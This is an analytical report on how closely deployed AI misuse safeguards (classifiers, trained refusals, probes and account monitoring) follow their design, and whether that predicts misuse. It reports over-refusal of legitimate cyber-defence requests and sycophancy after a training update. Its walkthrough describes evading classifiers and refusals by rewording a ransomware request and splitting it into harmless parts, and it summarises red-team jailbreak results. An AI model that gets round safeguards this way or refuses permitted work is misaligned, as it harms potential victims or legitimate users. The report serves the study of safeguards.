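# Whether adherence to designed safeguards predicts misuse of deployed AI systems

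## What does it mean for an AI safeguard to work as designed?

General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, can help with a very wide range of tasks, including harmful ones. A model that finds security flaws for a network's owner will also find them for an intruder. Companies that offer such systems to the public therefore add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or limit harmful use. Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or to do something the provider's policy forbids. Damage that an AI agent does without anyone asking for it is a different problem, although some of the same safeguards help protect against it.

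Adherence is how closely a safeguard in operation matches its written design. The design may appear in a usage policy, a technical report, or a safety framework, where developers set out what protections a more capable model will get. The safeguard in operation is what the company's software and staff do on a given day. People who evaluate health and social programmes have long worried about gaps between design and practice, and they call the degree of match implementation fidelity.

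Whether closer adherence to a safeguard's design means less misuse is an empirical question. It is harder to answer than it looks because many other factors affect whether a safeguard that runs as designed prevents harm.

### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

In a hypothetical case, a man wants a program that will encrypt a dental clinic's files so that he can demand a ransom. He opens an account with an AI provider.

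Account checks come first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists identity verification and tiered access among the measures that its members use or study. Under tiered access, the public gets a restricted version, and people the company has vetted may get more. The man gives an email address and a payment card and gets the ordinary tier, which for some models lacks the most dangerous functions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. The group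 includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, according to Fortune (2026).

An input classifier, a separate model that scores each request and can block it immediately, then checks the man's first message. Developers build classifiers in several ways, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the trade-offs of each. A company can ask a language model whether a text is harmful, which takes little work to set up but adds computation and delay to every request. It can train a dedicated model on examples of harmful and harmless text. Or it can use a probe, a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal activations (the intermediate results of its calculations). Probes are fast and need little computation, but engineers generally have to retrain them for each new model version. For every type, someone sets a threshold, and requests that score above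 it are blocked. The man's message contains the word "ransomware", and the classifier blocks it. He rewrites it as a request for a backup tool that encrypts a folder, deletes the originals and shows no window on the screen, and the score drops below the threshold.

The request now reaches the model, where the safeguard is refusal, a trained tendency to decline certain requests. Developers train it with examples of declined requests and ratings of the model's answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the weakness of this method is that it changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that declines a blunt request may comply when the user rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in another context. An input that succeeds in this way is called a jailbreak. Suppose the model declines to write the backup tool. The man then asks for the parts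 one at a time, first a routine that searches for files and then one that encrypts them, and the model supplies both because each is ordinary programming.

An output classifier scores the model's answers, in some systems while the model is still producing them, so that it can cut an answer off partway. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers on both inputs and outputs that block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These would therefore let the man's code through even when working perfectly. A classifier for cyber abuse might stop the code, or might let it through if each fragment looks harmless on its own.

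The remaining safeguard is monitoring, the review of logged use, often across many conversations. It may reveal that the file search, the encryption routine and a draft of a ransom note all came from one account within a week. A human reviewer may look at the flagged conversations. The Forum considers reviewers better than software at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and few, and their work intrudes on users' privacy. The company can then end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. By that time the man may well have his program. These measures do more to prevent his next attempt than this one, and only while he cannot open another account.

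Leading developers run most of these layers together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. Anthropic's report on the safeguards of its ASL-3 standard, the tier for models with a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, covers real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, threat intelligence, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an evidence review with an advisory panel from some 30 countries, calls this layering defence-in-depth. If one safeguard fails, another may still hold.

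The exception is open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and change. The file includes the model's trained refusals but not the developer's account checks or monitoring. Users can remove the refusals by further training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second edition of the same review, and developers cannot recall a file once people have copied it.

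### What counts as adherence

The clearest account of adherence comes from research on health and social programmes. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) defines fidelity as the degree to which a programme is "delivered as intended" and measures it by adherence, which has four parts: content, coverage, frequency and duration. All four apply to AI safeguards with little change.

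Content is the part of an intervention that is meant to produce its effect. One parenting programme in the review consisted of thirteen sessions with set materials, and trained coders watched videotapes to score how closely the trainers followed them. The content of an AI safeguard is the rule it is supposed to apply. If the policy on cyber abuse changed in June and the deployed classifier still applies the March version, adherence is poor even if the classifier runs smoothly.

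Coverage is whether everyone who should receive the programme does. For an AI safeguard, it is the share of traffic, products and users the safeguard applies to. Products might include a phone app, a new voice mode, and the programming interface through which other companies build on the model. The design may leave some of these out. For example, the Frontier Model Forum mentions that detailed monitoring might be inappropriate for users who work with classified information. If the design exempts these users, leaving their accounts unmonitored still adheres to it.

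Frequency means that the safeguard runs as often as its design prescribes, which for a classifier is usually on every request. A classifier does not meet this standard if engineers have set it to let requests through unscored whenever the servers are overloaded, and a patient attacker could learn the hours when this happens.

For an AI safeguard, duration means two things. The safeguard should hold throughout a long conversation, and it should still hold after the company updates the model. The second condition takes work to meet, because probes need to be retrained for each version. Shortfalls in duration are common in the older field. One evaluation that Carroll and colleagues cite found that staff at a residential treatment programme for adolescents had logged only about half the required hours on the prescribed activities.

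Besides these four parts, Carroll and colleagues describe moderators, the conditions that raise or lower adherence. Two of these are complexity and vagueness. Family doctors, for example, were almost twice as likely to follow detailed recommendations as vague ones. Similarly, a ban on "harmful cyber assistance" is probably harder to apply consistently than a list of the functions a model must not write. Another moderator is facilitation, which means giving staff manuals, training and feedback. The equivalents for AI safeguards are labelling guides for reviewers and tests after each release. However, Carroll and colleagues found no study that had measured the effect of facilitation on fidelity.

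Quality of delivery is a more awkward moderator, because the design document determines whether poor quality counts as poor adherence. A trainer can deliver every session badly, and a classifier can score every request but catch very little misuse. An inaccurate classifier complies with a design that requires only that it screen all requests, but not with one that also sets an error rate it fails to meet. Most disputes about whether a safeguard "works" can't progress until the parties distinguish whether it is running from how often it is right.

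The comparison with public health is weakest for the last moderator, participant responsiveness. Elderly patients in the studies that Carroll and colleagues reviewed skipped their pills because of side effects or mild symptoms. The man with the ransomware is studying the safeguard and repeatedly trying to defeat it, so adherence on ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to adherence under attack. Participant responsiveness also covers the people who deliver a programme, and for them the comparison works well. Teachers who disliked a drug-prevention course followed it less closely, and a product team with a queue of complaints from wrongly blocked customers has a reason to loosen a threshold.

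Carroll and colleagues want evaluators to measure adherence so that they avoid what the paper calls a Type III error, which is blaming a programme's design for a failure of delivery. They cite programmes that achieved more when staff implemented them well, but say their own framework still needs empirical testing. The same error is easy to make with AI. If misuse continues after a company introduces a classifier, the rule it enforces may be wrong or the classifier may be missing from half the products, and these problems need different fixes.

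### From the written design to harm

A company writes a design, engineers turn it into a running configuration, and the configuration produces some behaviour on real requests. Adherence concerns these steps. Some of the people who mean harm then get the help they wanted, which is successful misuse, and some of those go on to do harm. Misuse and harm are outcomes, and evidence about one step is not necessarily evidence about the next.

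The sequence can break in five ways.

| What goes wrong | Invented example | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| The design permits the harm | A provider's classifiers cover weapons only, and a user gets help with a romance scam. | High |
| The safeguard is not running | Engineers launch a voice product and forget to connect the output classifier. | Low |
| It runs but errs | A classifier gives a plain request for ransomware the score of a homework question. | Depends on whether the design sets an error rate |
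| The user evades it | A user spreads one attack over six harmless-looking questions and two accounts. | Often high on ordinary traffic, lower under attack |
| The user goes to another system | A blocked user downloads an open-weight model and gets the program there. | High |

A provider can adhere perfectly to its design and harm can still follow if the design permits it, if the user goes to another system, or if a classifier errs and the design sets no error rate. When safeguards tighten on one system and misuse moves to another, the shift is called displacement. In that case, the provider's records would show a success even though the harm still occurred.

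Safeguard designs that permit some harms are common, and often deliberate. Anthropic states that its ASL-3 deployment measures do not aim to address issues unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stop non-universal jailbreaks (those that do not work across a wide range of requests), or withhold single facts that are commonly available. A company has good reasons to concentrate on the worst outcomes, but full adherence to this design does not predict whether people will misuse the system for fraud. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) finds that developers' safety frameworks generally place less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery.

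Conversely, a product can lack a safeguard, and so have low adherence, without being misused if no malicious person has tried it yet.

### Four quantities

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that a safeguard catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Lowering a classifier's threshold raises both, which burdens legitimate users. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity by mistake. Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs in real use, for example per 100,000 exchanges.

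A hypothetical example shows how the three interact. Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful (a prevalence of 10 per 100,000). A classifier with a recall of 90% catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If coverage then falls to 80% of traffic and misuse is spread evenly, the classifier catches 72 harmful exchanges. If half of the misuse takes place in the uncovered 20%, because users have learned where the gap is, it catches 45. In both cases, the classifier's recall would still be 90% if it were tested alone.

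Recall is also the hardest of these to measure in operation, because nobody has a list of the exchanges the safeguard missed. At the prevalence above, a reviewer would expect to find one harmful exchange in 10,000 chosen at random.

The fourth quantity, uplift, is how much access to an AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. If the man could have bought working ransomware from a criminal forum the same evening, the chatbot's program gave him little uplift. If he had no other way to get it, that one missed exchange may matter more than the other nine. A count of successful misuse is therefore only a rough measure of harm, and one can change without the other.

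### The evidence as it stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of evidence on how safeguards perform across the many real uses of general-purpose AI among the key challenges for policymakers, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. It adds that the existence of effective safeguards does not ensure safety, because their adoption and implementation can vary between developers and settings. There are also few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists.

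Part of the reason is that developers release and change models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them, as Bengio and colleagues explain in their November 2025 update. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that take part in a G7 reporting scheme for AI developers. Most of them combined measurements with expert judgement to manage risk, but few systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes.

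## How closely do refusals and classifiers follow their design?

### From a written policy to a refusal

To train a model not to help with violent attacks, staff first write out the categories of request it should decline, usually with examples of what to decline and what to answer. Staff or another model then produce sample requests, and graders rate the model's answers against the written policy. Training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Because the model learns from a finite set of examples, its tendency to refuse can be strong for requests that resemble them and weak for others.

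Training also serves other aims, which can lead a model to depart from its written rules. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, more likely to flatter its users, contrary to company guidelines that had not changed. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the weighting of feedback signals in training.

Evaluators score adherence by writing prompts that the model should decline under the policy and having a grader label each answer. The grader is usually another language model, or a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The refusal rate is the share of answers labeled as refusals. It depends on which parts of the policy the prompts cover and on what the grader counts as a refusal.

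### The terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in the organisation's taxonomy. Each prompt was a single text question, with no follow-up or jailbreak, and had three versions, one with a stated harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose, and one written as if from a researcher. Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as lower bounds because a real user can keep asking after a refusal.

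The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning that the request was dangerous, but then supplied the content. A program that searches for refusal phrases could count both groups as refusals, giving a rate of 72%.

Phrase-matching can also mistake refusals and harmless replies for harmful answers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that such a program had labelled as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised, or declined in words that were not on the program's list. A published refusal rate can therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell which without seeing the replies.

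Even a correct count of refusals doesn't show how useful the other answers were. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure this by running equivalent automated web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time, then grading how much more help each response gave. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond that baseline. If none of the full refusals did, roughly three-quarters of the other responses must have. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate and usable instructions.

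Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the evaluators kept the technical content the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research. Some of that rise might be intended, since developers want their models to help researchers. But the model cannot check the stated purpose, so a rule that depends on it stops only people who admit they intend harm.

Results also varied by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, automated planning and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. The pilot can't show whether the models departed from their design, because every model was graded against the organisation's own standard rather than its developer's policy. If a developer's policy never mentions operational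 security, a model that complies with requests about it may be following its design exactly.

Third parties had removed the safety training from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two lower the average refusal rate. If every model answered an equal share of the prompts, about 92 each, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of requests, and each model's refusal rate has a margin of error of around ten percentage points. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest in the pilot, but samples of this size can't separate models that score close together.

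### Tests against the developers' own rules

Measuring adherence in the strict sense means comparing a model's behavior with its developer's own rules. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both cover much more than misuse, including honesty, tone and political balance.

Ahmed and colleagues built an automated test from such documents. One model turns each statement of a specification into scenarios and then into prompts, a candidate model answers them, and a judge model classifies each answer as compliant or not. The main measure uses a developer's own model as both candidate and judge, because a company's model should at least follow the company's rules as judged by that company's model. The team tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each statement. Only three of the developers had a document to test against. On a scale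 where 1 means that every answer complied, Anthropic scored 0.816 on its own rules, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

The team chose prompts that would draw a range of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these scores don't estimate how often the models comply in ordinary use. A different selection would have moved every score. Google's rules came from a 2022 research paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and predate the Gemini models in the test. Some statements have nothing to do with preventing harm. For example, OpenAI's rules call for refusals of about one sentence without preaching, and Claude models did poorly on that statement because their refusals were long. A long, preachy refusal to give bomb-making instructions would fail this test even though it prevents misuse.

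Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, focused on rules worded as strict requirements. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents, kept those that an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response, and wrote four prompts for each, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. On the strict rules in their own developers' documents, Claude Haiku broke a rule in 0 of 88 prompts, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o in 58 of 160 (36.2%).

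The contrast is larger when counting rules instead of prompts, since GPT-4o broke 70.7% of OpenAI's strict rules at least once. Some of the gap comes from the documents, because every model in the comparison scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, including a Meta model with no connection to either company. The Claude models broke the Model Spec's strict rules on about 19% of prompts, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o. Age also explains some of the gap, since the tested version of GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used. They therefore ran GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that edition, on half of the prompts. It broke strict rules on 31.7% of them, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22% to 23% for the two Claude models.

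GPT-4o's overall compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.213 lower for adversarial requests than for plain ones, while the Claude models' scores barely changed. The score on adversarial requests is probably more relevant to misuse.

All of these rates depend on which model scores the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies rescore a sample, GPT-4o's violation rate on strict rules fell from 35.0% to 22.5% with one and rose to 42.5% with the other. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed. A buyer can therefore use such a test to choose between models, but should be wary of quoting a single percentage from it.

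*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports much lower figures. It used an automated auditor to hold multi-turn adversarial conversations with models, also searched for simpler failures, and checked the flagged transcripts against Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The violation rate for the constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate for the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

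GPT-4o has a violation rate of 11.7% in one study and 36.2% in another. Rhodes and Singer counted only strict rules, used different prompts, and tested each rule without some of its original qualifications, which they say inflates violations. The fall in violation rates across model generations is more informative than either figure, because each study used one method for both old and new models, and both found improvement. The scores may not predict behaviour in production.

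For misuse, the largest gap in these tests is that they leave out requests for prohibited content, so their scores give little direct evidence about the safeguards meant to stop it. Rhodes and Singer withheld 88 rules, 87 of them from the developers' own specifications, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers prohibit. They argue that the omission makes the models look worse, since models follow such rules most reliably. The terrorism pilot gives some reason to doubt this, at least for open-weight models and for topics other than weapons.

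Developers can authorise such tests on their own systems. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's suite for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how far they succeed.

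### Following a bad rule

A high adherence score is useful only if the rule being followed is a good one. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, the model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also add a disclaimer and offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that most models scored badly on this statement. In one example, the judges marked down every model shown for explaining how to perform CPR. The judges had applied the wording correctly, so training a model to score higher would have made it less useful to someone trying to help a person in cardiac arrest.

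In a more serious case, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal content standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Until then, a chatbot that flirted with a thirteen-year-old could have been following its design and would have passed an adherence test built from the document. Because the standards themselves were the problem, enforcing them more closely through better training or a more accurate classifier would have made things worse.

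### Classifiers built from a list of rules

A classifier is easier to compare with its design than a model's trained refusals are. The classifier is a separate component with its own threshold and a record of what it flagged, whereas refusal training spreads a rule through all of the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written list of permitted and restricted content. The company also calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one for Claude's general behaviour. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model without refusal training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to add variety, and an automated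 process adds simulated attacks. The team then trains an input classifier and an output classifier on this data.

Accuracy is part of this design, because in the last step the team looked for thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the rate of wrongful refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

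An early prototype was very hard to break but impractical to use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across nearly all questions in a field. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. In 113 reports, none of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

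One report at first appeared to succeed. The investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, a little under a hundred words. The safeguard clearly failed to work as designed, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the same work, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Broader rules led to more refusals. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list, which also covered biological, radiological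 and nuclear weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

The paper approximates recall with a set of synthetic attacks. The team kept only attacks that drew harmful answers from an unrestricted model, so a perfect safeguard would have stopped all of them. The model's own refusals stopped 14%, and the system with classifiers stopped over 95%. These results cover only ten questions about chemical weapons, and the developer generated the attacks itself.

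People did better than the synthetic attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the task. They had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could find out immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The grader, itself a language model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

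### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions from the same company. The earlier system judged a request and its answer separately, so it could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. A single classifier that read both was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute. The team then added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations.

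| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious failure here if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

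The clearest gain is in running cost. A safeguard that adds little expense is easier to run on every request, which probably helps coverage. Refusals fell less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper, but the earlier system refused only 0.073% when they measured it alongside the newer versions. The final version also refuses more than the two intermediate ones.

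The evidence on robustness rests on very few events. Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and one in 198,000 queries to the final version. With a single event, the final version's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per 1,000 queries, a range that includes the earlier system's rate. The drop is encouraging but could be partly luck. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

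The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The classifiers ran in shadow mode, scoring requests without blocking them, and about one query in 2,000 would have been refused. That figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and false alarms may well be the majority. It doesn't measure how much harmful traffic went unflagged. The paper reports no recall on real traffic, so its evidence on accuracy comes from red-teaming and stored attacks.

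Comparing recall figures from different companies requires similar care. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of OpenAI's biology safeguard detects whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising a disguised attack. High recall for a topic filter would mean only that nearly all biology conversations reach the second stage, which still has to find the harmful ones.

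### Does a second safeguard see what the first one missed?

Layered safeguards are most useful when they fail on different requests. Probes may fail on the same requests as refusals, because they read the activations of the same model whose refusals they are supposed to back up. If a probe only detects that the model is about to refuse, it will miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

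Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open models, using 2,248 harmful and harmless requests that they or earlier researchers had reworded to give a misleading first impression. A monitor can catch more harmful requests simply by flagging more requests overall, so they set each monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. Across models, the median share of harmful requests caught was 32% for the models' own refusals and 44% for a monitor that read the activations just before the reply began. Within a typical model, the gain was smaller, at about seven percentage points.

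That monitor's scores closely followed each model's decision to refuse. Of 38 variants, only those tied to the refusal decision clearly beat it. The labelling problem described earlier also inflated the apparent gain, because the monitor got credit for catching requests that the model had declined in unusual words. When the team took the reading earlier, at the end of the user's request, the monitor was largely independent of the refusal decision but caught only 23%. In every model, a simple classifier based on word counts ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more reliably than this monitor did.

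Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, caught about 40% at the same false alarm rate without access to the models' activations. This result supports pairing refusals with a safeguard built separately from the model.

The findings do not apply directly to Anthropic's probe, which reads activations throughout the answer, draws on much more training data and covers a narrower subject. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with an external classifier's errors than two external classifiers' errors overlapped with each other, and that combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than using either alone. They did not test whether the probe's errors were independent of the model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues found little independence of this kind in their study.

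### Refusing the wrong people

A safeguard also departs from its design when it blocks people it was meant to serve. Cybersecurity is a hard case, because defenders study malware and look for weaknesses much as attackers do. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders. Campbell did the work at Scale, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

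The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, and some other answers were too vague to use. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an incident. It was zero for reading logs, which involves few attack terms. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained terms common in attacks, such as "exploit".

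Campbell describes these refusals as safety working exactly as designed, which is true only if the design is to refuse anything that sounds like an attack. Under a policy that allows authorised defence, each one is an error. A benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests would not detect these errors, and a model that refuses everything would get the best score on it.

Averages over all traffic can hide the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general, and the probe in the later work flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A refusal rate of 0.05% across millions of conversations could still mean a much higher rate for a working chemist.

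Stating a legitimate purpose did not help the defenders. When Campbell removed statements of authorisation from refused prompts, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In the terrorism pilot, compliance was much higher when the user claimed to be a researcher. In both cases, a claim that the model could not verify changed the outcome, although the pilot compared the researcher claim with an open threat, while Campbell compared a claim of authorisation with no claim.

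Campbell proposes that providers treat authorisation as a signal from the system, separate from the text of the prompt. OpenAI's trusted access programme for Astra takes a similar approach, so the model has less need to judge from a single message whether someone asking about malware is defending or attacking a network.

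## How closely do monitoring and account enforcement follow their design?

Monitoring depends more on people than a refusal or a blocking classifier does. Even when the software flags misuse correctly, the flag can sit in a queue or a reviewer can make the wrong decision about it.

### Six steps and their measures

The company first stores conversations in logs that staff or software can search. Automated systems flag some of the conversations. A person reads the flagged ones, and the company warns the user or closes the account. In rare cases it refers the matter to the police. Engineers then use the case to correct the safeguard.

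OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes much of this sequence. The automated tools include classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. User reports also produce flags, and people who think the company has made a mistake can appeal. But the policy sets no error rate for the flags, and its only deadline for handling user reports is "as quickly as possible". An outsider could confirm that every step exists but would have no standard for judging whether it works well enough.

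| Step | What would measure adherence | Public figures from OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Coverage: the share of traffic the company can review later | Lists of services, without shares of traffic |
| Automated flag | Recall and false positive rate | Totals of reports about child sexual abuse material |
| Human review | Time to action, and how often reviewers are right | Median times for some services in the EU |
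| Warning or ban | Share of bans that are correct, and share of banned users who return | Bans, appeals and reversals, from Anthropic |
| Referral to police | Share of qualifying cases referred, and how quickly | A total for one quarter, from OpenAI |
| Correction | Time from finding a failure to fixing it | Accounts of single cases, mostly without times |

### Traffic that nobody can review

If a provider promises a business customer that it will store none of the customer's conversations, it can still run a classifier while the model answers, but investigators will have no records to search afterwards. They therefore cannot spot misuse spread over many conversations, which is the main reason to have monitoring. When another company sells access to the model through its own cloud service, the developer may not know who the end user is. Exemptions for trusted customers, such as the users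 with classified work whom the Frontier Model Forum mentions, further reduce monitoring coverage.

Some of the limits appear in the companies' own documents. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company checks images uploaded to its "first-party products" (those it operates itself) against databases of known child abuse images. That wording doesn't commit Anthropic to the same check when a customer reaches Claude through another company's platform.

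The published figures cover even less. Anthropic's EU figures cover only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora 1 video generator, but not the programming interface (API). OpenAI may well monitor the API, but the EU report gives no figures for it. Serious attackers often work through software that calls a model automatically, and statistics on chat features give little information about them.

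### Ten thousand flags for 95 cases

Suppose 100 of the 10 million conversations a service handles are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers then receive about 10,095 flagged conversations, of which about one in 106 is harmful.

At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read the queue, and would see about one real case a day. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a day is probably more likely to dismiss the next flag too.

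Even careful review doesn't remove all the false positives. If reviewers judge 95% of flags correctly, they confirm 90 of the real cases and about 500 of the harmless ones, so around 85% of the users they confirm as dangerous would be innocent. Banning them all would anger some customers, but reporting them all to the police would be far worse.

Staff shortages lower the recall of the whole monitoring process without affecting the classifier's own recall. If the company can review only 2,000 of the flags and picks them at random, it will find about 19 of the 100 harmful conversations. The process then has a recall of about 19%, although the engineers can still truthfully report 95% for the classifier.

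Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising recall. With perfect recall, reviewers would see five more real cases, and the queue would be about as long. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01%, the queue would shrink to about 1,095 flags, and one in twelve would be real. A second automated check can have a similar effect. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 186 flags would remain, nearly half of them correct, but it would miss nine or ten more harmful conversations. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. Designers can't assume that it will, as Mishra and colleagues found with refusals and probes.

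Another option is to judge accounts instead of single conversations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks only patterns of behaviour across several sessions can reveal a credible threat. Finding those patterns requires long records of private conversations, so limits on coverage do more harm and privacy objections are stronger.

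### What the published counts can show

Neither company's main transparency page states what share of misuse its monitoring catches. The nearest figures are for reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for child abuse material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports filed in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, which detects known files, produced 12,614 of them, more than four-fifths, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Matching known files is much easier than recognising new material or judging a person's intentions.

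*Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports from OpenAI in the same period. OpenAI probably has many more users, and its earlier child safety report explained that several reports can concern the same person or file. The larger number therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's detection is better or that its users are worse.

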